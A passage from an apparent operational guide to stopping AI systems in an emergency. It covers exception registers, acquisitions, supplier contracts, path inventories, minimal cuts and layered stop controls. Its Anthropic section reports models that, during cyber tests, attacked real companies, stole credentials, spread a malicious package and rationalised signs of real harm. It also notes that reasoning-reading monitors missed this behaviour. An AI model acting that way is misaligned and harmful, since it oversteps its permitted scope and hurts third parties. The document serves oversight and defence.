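A register of exceptions lists every system, team and person outside a control. Each entry needs at least an owner, a reason, a compensating control and an end date. For emergency use it also needs the scope of the exception and a way to stop whatever it covers. The retailer's entry for its order-screening model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of checkout; deputy: the team's lead engineer |
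| Reason | The gateway adds a fifth of a second to each purchase |
| Scope | One model and one account; does not pass to anything they start |
| Controls skipped | Inspection and blocking at the gateway |
| Compensating control | The checkout software logs every call, and the model has its own key |
| How to stop it | The person on call revokes the key; the last trial took four minutes |
| End date | 30 June, when a faster gateway is due |

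In an emergency, the most useful field in an exception request is the one for how to stop the system. A system can be exempt from inspection and still be covered by the emergency stop. The checkout team has a good reason to avoid the delay of inspection, but no reason to use a key that the person on call cannot revoke. If a request doesn't include a way to stop the system, the approver can ask for one before agreeing.

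A few systems need to keep running when staff stop the rest. For example, a security team may use an agent to investigate the incident. The register should name a person who can stop that agent by hand, since it could be faulty as well.

An exception expires on its end date unless it is renewed. Whoever approves a renewal should be outside the team that benefits from it, and should ask whether the compensating control has worked since the last review. They should check the exception's scope as carefully as its end date. The flag at Anthropic did most of its damage because it covered more people than its designers intended, and a renewal that checked only the date could have let that continue.

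A register built from approved requests will miss exceptions that nobody requested, such as the old instructions at Anthropic. Staff can find some of these by reading the exemption settings in the controls. They can also compare the gateway's call count with the supplier's invoice. If the gateway counted 900,000 calls last month and the invoice lists a million, 100,000 calls bypassed the gateway. If the register accounts for only 60,000 of those, staff have 40,000 left to explain. An outside tester can find more exceptions. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring. *Reading It For The Cybers* reports that the tester found several new weaknesses and that Anthropic has repaired some of them.

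The register would give an attacker a list of the weakest points, which is a good reason to restrict who can read it. But the people on call need access at any hour, including when the company's normal login system is down. A printed copy in a safe is crude but would work. A strict approver could keep the register short by refusing most requests, but as with production reviews, some people would then hide their work, and nobody would have a key to revoke for it.

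### Acquired companies

A bought company often keeps its own user accounts, login system and supplier contracts for years. Suppose the retailer buys an online shoe shop that has its own refund agent and uses the same model supplier under a separate contract. When refunds go wrong across the group, the retailer's staff suspend the retailer's account with the supplier, believing it covers the whole group. The shoe shop's agent uses another account, so it keeps issuing refunds. The only administrator who could suspend that account left after the sale, and the supplier will not take instructions from a company that is not the customer of record for that account.

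The seller sometimes runs the old systems for several months under a transition agreement. During that time, the buyer owns the business but has to ask the seller to stop the software.

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI shutdown that failed because of an acquisition. The closest comparison is the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which did not involve AI. Change passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and the insurance and health-services company UnitedHealth Group bought it in October 2022. In written testimony to Congress in May 2024, UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, said that criminals had used stolen credentials to enter a Change remote-access portal on 12 February. The portal did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Nine days later the criminals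 released ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

UnitedHealth required this protection on systems open to the outside. Witty told senators that Change had older technology, which UnitedHealth had been upgrading since the purchase. Sixteen months after the purchase, the upgrade had not reached this portal. UnitedHealth's policy was therefore misleading about the system it had inherited. A central stop control can be misleading in the same way when it does not cover acquired systems.

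UnitedHealth contained the attack by immediately cutting its connections to Change's data centres. Witty testified that the ransomware did not spread beyond Change, so the disconnection seems to have worked. But pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many hospitals and doctors could not submit claims or receive payment for weeks. By the time he testified, UnitedHealth had advanced more than 6.5 billion dollars to healthcare providers. It later reported that the attack cost it about 3 billion dollars in 2024. These figures do not isolate the cost of the disconnection, because the ransomware had already disabled many of the systems.

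A buyer of an AI-enabled system could face the same choice. If the shoe shop's refund agent, orders and deliveries share one network link, cutting it stops all three.

### Whether to integrate early or isolate

A buyer can move an acquired company onto the buyer's systems quickly, or keep the two companies' systems apart until somebody has examined the acquired ones. Early integration brings the acquired agents under the buyer's login system, logging and stop controls. It also gives any faulty or compromised agent a route into the buyer's business and creates dependencies that make a later disconnection expensive. Staff may also have to move systems they do not yet understand.

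Isolation is quick to set up and leaves few links to cut, but it leaves the acquired company's weaknesses in place and protects the buyer more than anyone else. An isolated shoe shop, for example, can still pay wrong refunds to its own customers. Isolation also tends to last, because the buyer's staff are busy and nothing seems to be wrong.

Change Healthcare offers some support for each side. The unprotected portal is an argument for bringing an acquired company up to the buyer's standard quickly. The successful disconnection is an argument for keeping a boundary that staff can close. The sensible order is probably to take over the power to stop things in the first weeks and to join the data and networks later. The buyer can obtain administrator accounts and supplier contacts without connecting anything else. Before it connects an acquired system, it should be able to show that:

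- its own staff have logged in as administrators to the acquired company's login system and to its account with each model supplier;
- someone has listed the models and agents in use, with the credentials each one holds;
- every remote login needs a second proof of identity;
- staff can cut the agents' access without cutting orders and payments;
- staff have tried the disconnection and recorded what stopped working.

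Until then, the isolated system belongs in the register of exceptions, with an owner and an end date. If it still fails one of these conditions after that date, the buyer must either pay for the work or turn the system off, and the work may not be worthwhile for a small acquired agent.

### Anthropic and Irregular

When an outside supplier runs an agent's environment, the customer may not know what the agent can reach. Irregular, a security company, builds and helps run cybersecurity tests for Anthropic. In some of these tests, a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the cyberattack filters that Anthropic puts on its public products,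 because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real systems during tests. In four runs of one test, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

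| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems; nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reports in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts and halts all cyber evaluations the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
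| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Anthropic halted the tests less than a day after it began looking, but detection took far longer. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. He did not yet know about the January incident, which went undetected for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

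There was time to intervene, since Anthropic reported in September that each run had lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Even an hourly check of network traffic would have had at least ten chances to catch a run. According to *Reading It For The Cybers*, Anthropic's automated monitor read only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which all the incidents took place. If the monitor selects exchanges independently at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange from a run of 100. The monitor also works after the event, so a detection would have helped more with the next run than with the current one.

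### Searching for the paths afterwards

Anthropic first used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. This review missed a set of transcripts from machines that also turned out to be online, and Anthropic found these only while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, for a model to read. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

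The first review relied on the company's assumptions about which machines were online, and a mistaken assumption of that kind had caused the incidents. After such a failure, searching everything for direct evidence is safer than searching only where someone expects trouble. Few organisations could read 481 million transcripts, but most could search a year of network logs for unexpected addresses, if the supplier keeps them and hands them over. Casar's letter asked whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was responsible for reading them. He complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

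Network logs are also useful because the model does not write them. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the incident because that text led them to classify it as causing no real harm. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Casar objects that nobody outside the company can check its claims about safeguards without the logs.

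### Whether the environment or the model was at fault

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. It withdrew much of that explanation in September. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with changed evidence, it concluded that the models had explained away signs that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (2026) emphasizes the supplier's role more, because one partner had built all four tests.

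The disagreement matters less than it seems for stopping a system. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and a customer can check a connection today, although it cannot retrain a supplier's model. The research model stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the check has to come from outside the model.

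According to Anthropic's summary of the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent in a supplier's environment should therefore also have a simple way to end its task and report a problem, although no one should rely on the agent to use it.

### What Anthropic changed

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added more layers. One is a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

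Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to connect the test environment, by default, to nothing except the model's own service, and to verify this before each evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the test is solvable, because agents tend to look elsewhere when a task is impossible. Prompts should set limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment that may be false. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope should end the exercise if the model leaves it.

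The same post describes a wider clean-up, most of which took place before July. From early April, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to its most sensitive systems, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Few companies would put that much work into old systems unless an incident forced them to. Still, Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The retired services had no part in the July incidents, because the open connection was in an environment outside the company. A clean-up that covers only a company's own systems can therefore miss its riskiest connection.

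### Stop terms in supplier contracts

Anthropic could halt the tests quickly, presumably because it controlled the models. A customer usually controls neither the model nor the environment, so it needs the supplier's agreement in advance. The contract should state who can stop what, how fast, and how the customer will know that the shutdown worked. The times below are examples, and a payment agent may need shorter ones.

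| Subject | Term | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Named people on each side can order a stop at any hour; the supplier may also stop on its own judgement | An unannounced call to the emergency number |
| Scope | The stop covers the customer's agents, their sub-agents, and queued and scheduled work | Lists of running and waiting work from before and after the stop |
| Speed | New actions end within 15 minutes and queued work within an hour | Times from both companies' logs |
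| Reach | The environment connects only to listed addresses | A connection test before each run, and network logs afterwards |
| Notice | Each side tells the other within 24 hours of suspecting an unauthorised action | The date of the first alert in its records |
| Subcontractors | The same terms apply to them | Their names and signed terms |

The proof matters because a supplier can be honestly mistaken. Irregular did not know that its machines were online, so it could have signed a false statement in good faith that they were offline. A connection test takes minutes and does not depend on what the supplier believes.

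Suppliers and their customers have to notify each other of faults. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and told Irregular on the following Monday. A supplier may run similar environments for other customers, who stay exposed until it learns of the fault. But notice alone is not enough if the information arrives by chance. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at its data vendors who had used a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web, but the route had been open for several weeks. Stopping it faster after the tip would have made almost no difference, so money would have been better spent on the supplier's logging than on a shorter deadline.

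Suppliers have fair reasons to resist some of these terms. A customer that can stop a shared service could interrupt other customers, so the right to stop it should cover only the customer's own agents and data. The supplier will charge more to have staff who can answer at any hour, and it may want payment for work that a false alarm interrupts. The customer should usually agree to this payment if the amount is fixed beforehand, because an employee who fears an unlimited bill will hesitate to order the stop.

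Small customers often have to accept a standard contract. They can still protect their own systems by giving the supplier's agent narrow, revocable credentials and a connection they can block, but these measures don't control what the agent does elsewhere. If the agent has already copied customer records into the supplier's environment, or has its own internet access, it can keep running after the customer revokes its credentials. A customer that cannot obtain the right to stop such an agent should keep it away from payments and sensitive records, or choose a different supplier. The contract should also cover what happens if the supplier withdraws the model and the customer needs a fallback.

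## Finding every path through which the system acts

In an emergency, the person on call needs a list with one entry for each path through which an AI system acts, because two paths in the same product may need different stop controls. An ordinary list has one entry for each product, so the retailer's refund assistant appears once, even though it pays refunds through customer chat, a retry job and a forgotten direct connection.

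### Tracing actions back to models

The obvious way to build the inventory is to list the company's models and follow their outputs forward. But if a model is missing from the list, so are all its paths. It is safer to start from the actions that could do serious harm, because a company has fewer places where money leaves or records change than programs that might call a model. For the retailer, the steps are:

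1. List the harmful actions, such as paying a refund, deleting a record, emailing customers or refusing a claim.
2. Find the last system that each action passes through. Every refund passes through the payment service.
3. List all the accounts and keys that can trigger the action there, including any that nobody has used recently.
4. Find the programs that use each key and check what they read before they act. If any of it comes from a model, even through a file, record a path.
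5. Follow each model's outputs forward to other programs, reports and people.

Step 3 finds the retired refund agent's key, which a search of current traffic would miss. Step 4 leads from the payment service to the chat software, then to both of its connections to the model supplier.

Refusing a claim needs no key because an employee does it, so staff have to ask the refund team what it looks at before refusing one. The answer leads them to the spreadsheet of fraud scores, and from there to the analyst's nightly job. In step 5, they find the other team that copied the scores into its reports.

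Tracing a single action can take days in an old company, so it makes sense to begin with the actions that nobody can reverse.

### Where to look

No single record contains every path. How much staff find in each of these depends on how well the company keeps it.

| Source | What staff can find there | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway logs | Which programs call which model, and how often | Direct connections; models inside a supplier's product |
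| Credential use | Accounts that log in to the model or the payment service | The program behind a shared key |
| Network traffic | Connections to model suppliers from any company machine | Models on the company's own machines; anything on a supplier's network |
| Billing | The number of calls on each supplier account | Free trials; accounts on an employee's own card |
| Code search | Programs that contain a model's address, including retired ones | Lost source code; settings outside the code; whether the program still runs |
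| Scheduled jobs | Work that starts at night or at the end of the month | Schedules on a laptop or inside a supplier's product |
| Data lineage (records of where data came from and went) | Tables and reports that use a model's output | Copies in spreadsheets and emails |
| Purchase records | Products that individual departments bought | Free tools; AI features that a supplier added after the sale |
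| Interviews | Manual workarounds, and decisions that people base on a score | Whatever people forgot, never knew or would rather not mention |

How far back staff search matters as much as which sources they search. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it, including what activates it and which other agents it interacts with. A 60-day audit should catch a monthly job, but it can miss a quarterly one and will usually miss a yearly one. If the company keeps a year of logs, it is worth searching all of them.

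Shared keys are the main weakness of credential records. If six programs use one key, staff can see that something is calling the model but can't tell which one. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket advises in the same article giving each agent its own key, so that staff can tell which one is running out of control. Access can also depend on a setting in another company's platform. For example, an agent with a Microsoft login may be able to use Google's cloud because of a trust setting on Google's side, so staff have to check both platforms.

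Interviews are better for discovering paths than for ruling them out. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that server owners typically said they needed a server when asked, and that some were hoarding. Asking "What would you have to do by hand if this stopped tomorrow?" may uncover more AI-enabled systems than asking "Do you use AI?", since many people don't know that a score they see came from a model.

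### What each entry needs

The entry for the nightly fraud scores might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | The refund team refuses a claim |
| Route | Supplier's model → scoring job → spreadsheet → refund team |
| Owner | Head of refunds; deputy: the analyst who wrote the job |
| Credentials | The analyst's own account, until a separate one is ready |
| Trigger | Daily schedule, 2 a.m. |
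| Where outputs remain | The spreadsheet; another team's weekly report |
| Stop control | Cancel the schedule, hide the scores and tell the refund team |
| Who can use it | The person on call |
| What else stops | The weekly fraud report |
| Fallback | Employees check claims over 200 dollars by hand |
| Last tested | 14 May; took 25 minutes; the weekly report still had old scores |
| Evidence | Interview; list of scheduled jobs |

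The owner's name saves time during an incident. In Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*, the engineer Pete Apple explains that when hackers get into a server with no known owner, finding the owner delays the response. Staff can use the trigger and the places where outputs remain to work out what could still act after the model is off. If nobody has ever tested the stop control, the entry should read "never", because the person on call may assume a blank is an oversight.

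An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. Microsoft now reviews its computing resources about every six months, which may be too slow for agents, since they can gain a new tool in an afternoon. Automatically comparing the keys that the payment service accepts with those in the inventory each week would catch many changes with little effort.

### Estimating what is still missing

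At some point the searches stop turning up new callers, meaning programs or accounts that send requests to a model. Staff then need to know whether they have found nearly all of them or have only run out of places to look. Two independent searches give a rough answer. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Health researchers use the method to estimate how many deaths are missing from official records. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula:

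estimated total = found by search A × found by search B / found by both

Suppose one team searches the code and finds 80 callers, another searches network traffic and finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The traffic team found 48 of the code team's 80, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all callers, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. Together the teams found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so about 8 callers would still be missing from both lists.

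*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives an equivalent formula for the number of missing callers alone. Staff multiply the number of callers that only the code team found by the number that only the traffic team found, then divide by the number that both found: 32 × 12 / 48 = 8. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true number could be anywhere from 0 to about 16 because of chance.

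The assumption most likely to fail is that the searches are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a caller no more likely to be on the other. Both teams tend to find the busy, well-documented callers, which makes the overlap too large. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is then too low. If there were 100 callers and the two lists had 56 in common, the teams would have found 84 between them. The formula would estimate a total of about 86, so the teams would conclude that only 2 callers were missing when 16 were.

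Some callers may be invisible to both teams. Suppose 40 more run inside a supplier's product, where they appear in neither the company's code nor its network traffic. The teams still find 80 and 60, with 48 in common, so they estimate 100 callers when there are 140.

One search can also influence the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, notes that if the police and labour inspectors know about a death at work, the physician who examines the body probably does too, so the same death enters several registers. An engineer who looks at the gateway's dashboard before an interview creates the same kind of overlap. Habit can also create it. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, suggests that its outreach workers tended to go to familiar places in both counts.

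Missed matches make the estimate too high. If a program is "refund-bot" in the code and "svc-pay-7" in the network records, staff may count it as two callers. Missing 6 of the 48 matches would raise the estimated total from 100 to about 114. New callers that appear between the searches can also raise the estimate, so both teams should work in the same week.

Staff cannot test whether two lists are independent if they have no others. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, though it found only one study that used three. A company that can do only two searches should base them on records with different origins. The Bohol study found that two of its sources depended heavily on each other, so it merged them before comparing them with church records. Staff could merge the gateway's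 logs with the results of any interviews in which people relied on those logs.

Searches usually overlap too much, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. The estimate also gives a caller that sorts emails the same weight as one that pays refunds. Staff can make a separate estimate for callers that reach the payment service, but with only a few matches the result will be very uncertain.

### Finding the smallest cut

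Many paths in an inventory share parts, so staff can often close several at once. A dependency graph shows the shared parts, with a point for each model, program, key, file and tool, and an arrow wherever one passes something to another. A cut is a set of points that, once blocked, leaves no route from a model to the harmful action. The smallest cut, the one with the fewest points, usually gives the person on call the least to do.

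The retailer's inventory contains these routes to a refund:

| Path | Route |
|---|---|
| Chat | Model → gateway → chat software → refund key → payment service |
| Chat, backup connection | Model → direct connection → chat software → refund key → payment service |
| Email complaints | Model → gateway → email software → refund key → payment service |

Staff could block the gateway and the direct connection, but revoking the refund key closes all three routes with one action. Shutting down the payment service would also take one action, but it would stop the refunds that employees approve by hand.

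Now suppose that the chat software saves approved refunds in a file whenever it can't reach the payment service. A scheduled job that everyone has forgotten pays them at 2 a.m. with the finance department's key. This adds a route:

Model → gateway or direct connection → chat software → file → nightly job → finance key → payment service

Staff revoke the refund key at 4 p.m., see the payments stop and go home. The chat software treats the revoked key as a connection problem and saves each new refund in the file for the nightly job. At 30 wrong refunds an hour, 300 are waiting by 2 a.m., when the job runs and pays out 15,000 dollars. The smallest shutdown that stops the refunds but keeps the payment service running therefore has to disable both the refund key and the nightly job.

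Blocking the gateway and the direct connection at 4 p.m. would have kept new refunds out of the file, but the job would still have paid any already there. Staff should therefore treat every file or queue that holds a model's outputs as a starting point on the graph, as they do each model.

Karl Menger's 1927 theorem helps staff check a proposed cut. It implies that the smallest cut has as many points as the largest number of routes that share no point between start and finish. If staff can trace three such routes to the payment service, blocking any two points along the way will leave at least one route open. They can find the smallest cut by hand in a small graph, and standard software can find it in a graph with thousands of points. The software can also give a high weight to points that other work needs, so that the cut avoids them where possible. The finance key would be one of these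 points if the retailer also uses it to pay suppliers.

### Dependencies that prevent a stop

Staff may know what to cut off and still be unable to do it because something the company can't do without depends on the AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) derive requirements for this problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They apply several safety engineering methods to a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. One is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as keeping control over a process. Analysts use it to find ways that control could be lost even when no part has broken.

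The analysis begins with losses the company would find unacceptable. It then lists hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses under the worst conditions. Hazard H-8 is a deployment with dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown. The company could lose its reputation, revenue or control over its infrastructure and code as a result.

Carlucci and colleagues derive the requirements by inverting the hazard. They state what must never happen, how to recover if it does, and what to do if it has already caused losses. The examples in the last column apply these requirements to the retailer.

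| Requirement | What it demands | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| SC-8a: prevent | No technical or operational dependency may prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point during operation | Let a team rely on the refund agent only after it has worked for a day without it |
| SC-8b: recover | If such a dependency arises, detect it and restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the AI continues any safety-relevant action | Suspend the agent's payments when a trial stop fails, until one succeeds |
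| SC-8c: remedy | If being unable to stop has caused losses, stop or isolate the AI by other means, such as cutting its network or revoking its credentials, and remove the dependency before redeployment | Revoke the agent's keys, repair the damage and build a fallback before restarting |

SC-8b is probably the hardest requirement to follow. It requires the retailer to suspend an agent that is paying refunds correctly, only because its stop control has failed. A manager with customers waiting will be tempted to leave the agent on and repair the control later.

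The next step in STPA is to consider how a command can be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, mistime it, or end it too soon or too late. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios and another to group them into roughly 30 types. In several of these, a cut that looks right on a graph could fail. The causes include stored credentials, leftover processes, and a program that has moved to a different machine without the knowledge of whoever sends the stop command. The team also found that published frameworks describe a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it, though a company may have named someone internally.

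The hazards are a list of things to check, because Carlucci and colleagues built their generic developer from public documents and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice. Other analysts could reasonably draw the system differently and find other hazards, and the use of language models may have skewed the choice of scenarios. The paper does not rank the hazards, because the data needed are private, so a manager with a small budget cannot tell from it whether to address H-8 first.

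A company that applies the method to its own systems would get more specific results, but it still could not prove that it meets SC-8a, because its search may have missed a dependency that blocks a shutdown. Finding even one such dependency would show that the company does not meet SC-8a.

### Planned interruptions

The most direct way to find out who depends on a system is to switch it off briefly and see what breaks. Google, Microsoft and GitHub have done this with ordinary software, and the same method can reveal undeclared consumers of a model's output.

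Google had a set of test servers that it never meant real services to use. Experimental services used them because they were convenient, and some of those services gradually became critical. Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, recount that a few hours of downtime then caused widespread alarm. Google now interrupts these servers every quarter. The servers' owners send a warning, then block everyone except a small list of approved services for several hours, quickly reversing the block if a major problem appears. Afterwards they receive a list of the services that shouldn't have been using the servers and help the owners of those services move them elsewhere. Regular interruptions also discourage new dependencies, because, as Google's *Service Level Objectives* observes, people rely on the service they get more than on what its owners promised.

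Microsoft used a slower version, which it calls a scream test, to find the owners of servers that seemed idle. Microsoft usually spent a week on each stage:

1. A message at login asks users to contact the IT department.
2. The server restarts every four hours.
3. All its services stop.
4. The team asks for permission to remove it.

The team put 15,000 servers through this process in seven months and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days. This is stronger evidence that the process finds owners than that it finds undeclared consumers, because an owner who responds may not know about every other user of the server.

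An interruption can miss anyone who does not need the system while it is off. If a job reads the fraud scores at one moment each day, a one-hour interruption at a random time has a 1 in 24 chance of catching it. A full day will catch it but will probably miss a monthly report, and longer interruptions do more damage. GitHub (2018) cancelled a week-long interruption of an old notification service as too disruptive and instead scheduled interruptions of a few hours, then a day, then a week. When it retired another feature in 2024, it began with a one-hour interruption, followed by one of eight hours. GitHub's *Paused* (2022) reports that a 12-hour interruption of some old connections changed the company's understanding of the effect on users, and that it postponed removing the connections.

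Staff can't rely on complaints when they interrupt a model's output. No customer will complain if blank fraud scores cause the refund software to approve more refunds. Staff therefore need to record every failed request during the interruption and monitor the decisions downstream. They also need to choose carefully what to block, because the refund team will notice within the hour if the spreadsheet disappears, but not if only the nightly job stops.

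Some systems are too dangerous to turn off just to find out who uses them. A hospital, for example, should not do this with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff also should not do it if nobody is sure how to restart the system, which is common with legacy systems, or if there is no fallback for its work. An agent may be halfway through a change, having deleted an old record but not yet written the new one, so staff should let it finish its current tasks before turning it off.

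The danger of an interruption is hard to judge because its purpose is to find unknown users, and one of them may be critical. Google's *Emergency Response* reports that most of the company's deliberate failures go as planned, but it also discusses emergencies that such tests cause. When staff can't rule out serious harm, they can use a notice like the one in Microsoft's first stage, or watch who reads the output without blocking anyone. The hospital could keep delivering every sepsis warning while it spends several months logging which accounts and machines read them, and then talk to their owners.

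## Building stop controls at several levels

The inventory shows staff which paths lead to a harmful action, and each path needs a control. Blocking the smallest cut may not be enough, because a control may be slow, miss some of the traffic or break something else. An organisation therefore needs controls at several levels, so that the person on call can start with the narrowest one that covers the harm and move to a broader one if the actions continue.

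### Eight controls, from narrow to broad

The order below is approximate, because blocking a single network connection can stop less than revoking a key that six programs share. The times are also rough and depend on how the organisation built its systems.

| Control | Time to take effect | What keeps running | Can an old system support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | Seconds, or whenever the program next reads its settings | Queued work and every other path | Only if somebody can change its code |
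| Removal of a tool or permission | Seconds to minutes | The model and its other tools | Often not, if one account holds every permission |
| Gateway block | Seconds | Direct connections; calls already forwarded | Yes, if staff can change the address it calls |
| Queue and scheduler pause | Seconds to minutes | Items that a program has already taken | Usually |
| Credential revocation | Minutes to hours | Tokens already in use; other keys | Often only by hand |
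| Network block | Seconds to minutes | The program itself, behind the block | Yes, but other traffic on the link stops too |
| Compute termination | Seconds to minutes | Actions already sent; automatic replacements | Yes, though nobody may know how to restart it |
| Withdrawal by the provider | Minutes to days | Queues, stored outputs, backup models | Yes, unless it runs its own copy of the model |

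A feature flag is a setting that the program itself checks. The retailer's refund software reads the flag before calling the model and, if it is off, sends the complaint to an employee instead. Many programs keep a copy of their settings to save time. A program that refreshes its copy every five minutes can keep calling the model for up to five minutes after the stop order, and one that reads its settings only at start-up will continue until somebody restarts it. The trade publication TechTarget therefore recommends pushing the stop command to the agent's software, which is faster than waiting for the software to check for it.

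Removing a tool or permission leaves the model working but takes away one thing it can do, such as paying refunds. The payment service has to enforce the removal, because if staff only delete the tool from the model's tool list, the software still has the key to the payment service, and another part of it may still pay refunds. An old system may have a single account that can do everything, so staff can't remove the right to pay refunds without also removing the right to look up orders.

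Staff can use the gateway to block every call from one program, or every call to one model, without changing the program. The program may then switch to a backup, as the refund software did.

Pausing a queue prevents programs from taking more items from it, and pausing a scheduler prevents timed jobs from starting. The waiting items stay in the queue, so staff can sort the good from the bad later, whereas emptying the queue would lose legitimate refunds. Upstream programs keep adding items during the pause, and the backlog can overload the system on restart. This control often suits old batch systems because staff can hold a job without changing its code. Some schedulers run every missed job as soon as the pause ends, so staff may need to cancel the missed runs.

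Revoking a credential stops every program that uses it, including programs nobody has listed. That makes it one of the best controls against unknown paths, but its timing is hard to predict, as explained below.

A network block works on almost any old system because it does not depend on the software. It cannot stop refunds while allowing order enquiries if both use the same connection. Many firewalls check only new connections, so staff may also have to close the open ones. The program keeps retrying during the block and may resume its work as soon as someone lifts it.

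Compute termination ends the running program or shuts down its machine, which can leave a change half made. In many modern systems, supervising software detects that a program has ended and starts a replacement within seconds. This is useful after a crash but undoes an emergency stop. Staff first have to set the number of copies that should be running to zero, then check that no new copy appears.

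When a provider withdraws a model, every customer of the hosted service loses access to it. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can keep using it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives its lowest technical readiness rating to restrictions that use software, special chip features or controls on consumer computers.

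*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models on commercial services. It finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but that none is adequate against a well-equipped state that runs the model itself. Further training can remove controls built into a model, but controls on the surrounding platform can survive. The ratings are mostly one author's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The findings give a company another reason to keep its stop controls outside the model, especially if it runs a copy that no provider can withdraw.

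### Why a revoked credential can keep working

When a program logs in, it often receives a token, a signed digital pass that it presents with each request. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), from the security company ERNW, explains that the receiving server checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer again. Revoking access at the issuer therefore may not affect a token already in use. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research networks, notes that for the same reason, the standard revocation method does not necessarily apply to signed tokens.

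In Microsoft's login service, Entra, an access token lasts an hour by default. The program also holds a refresh token, which it uses to get the next access token. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that administrators can revoke the refresh token but not the access token. If an agent received its access token one minute before the shutdown order, it can keep acting for another 59 minutes.

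Microsoft has partly closed this gap with continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies the receiving service when somebody disables an account or revokes its sessions. Microsoft says this is nearly immediate but can take up to 15 minutes. Both the program and the receiving service must support the feature, so an old program that nobody can update still keeps its access until the hour is up. The feature excludes guest accounts, which outside suppliers may use. Tokens in sessions that use the feature last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the notification to end access early.

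Removing an account from a group can take up to a day to take effect in every service, but revoking the account's sessions avoids that wait. Microsoft's guidance covers accounts for people, so it applies most directly when an agent or script runs under an employee's account, as the analyst's nightly job does.

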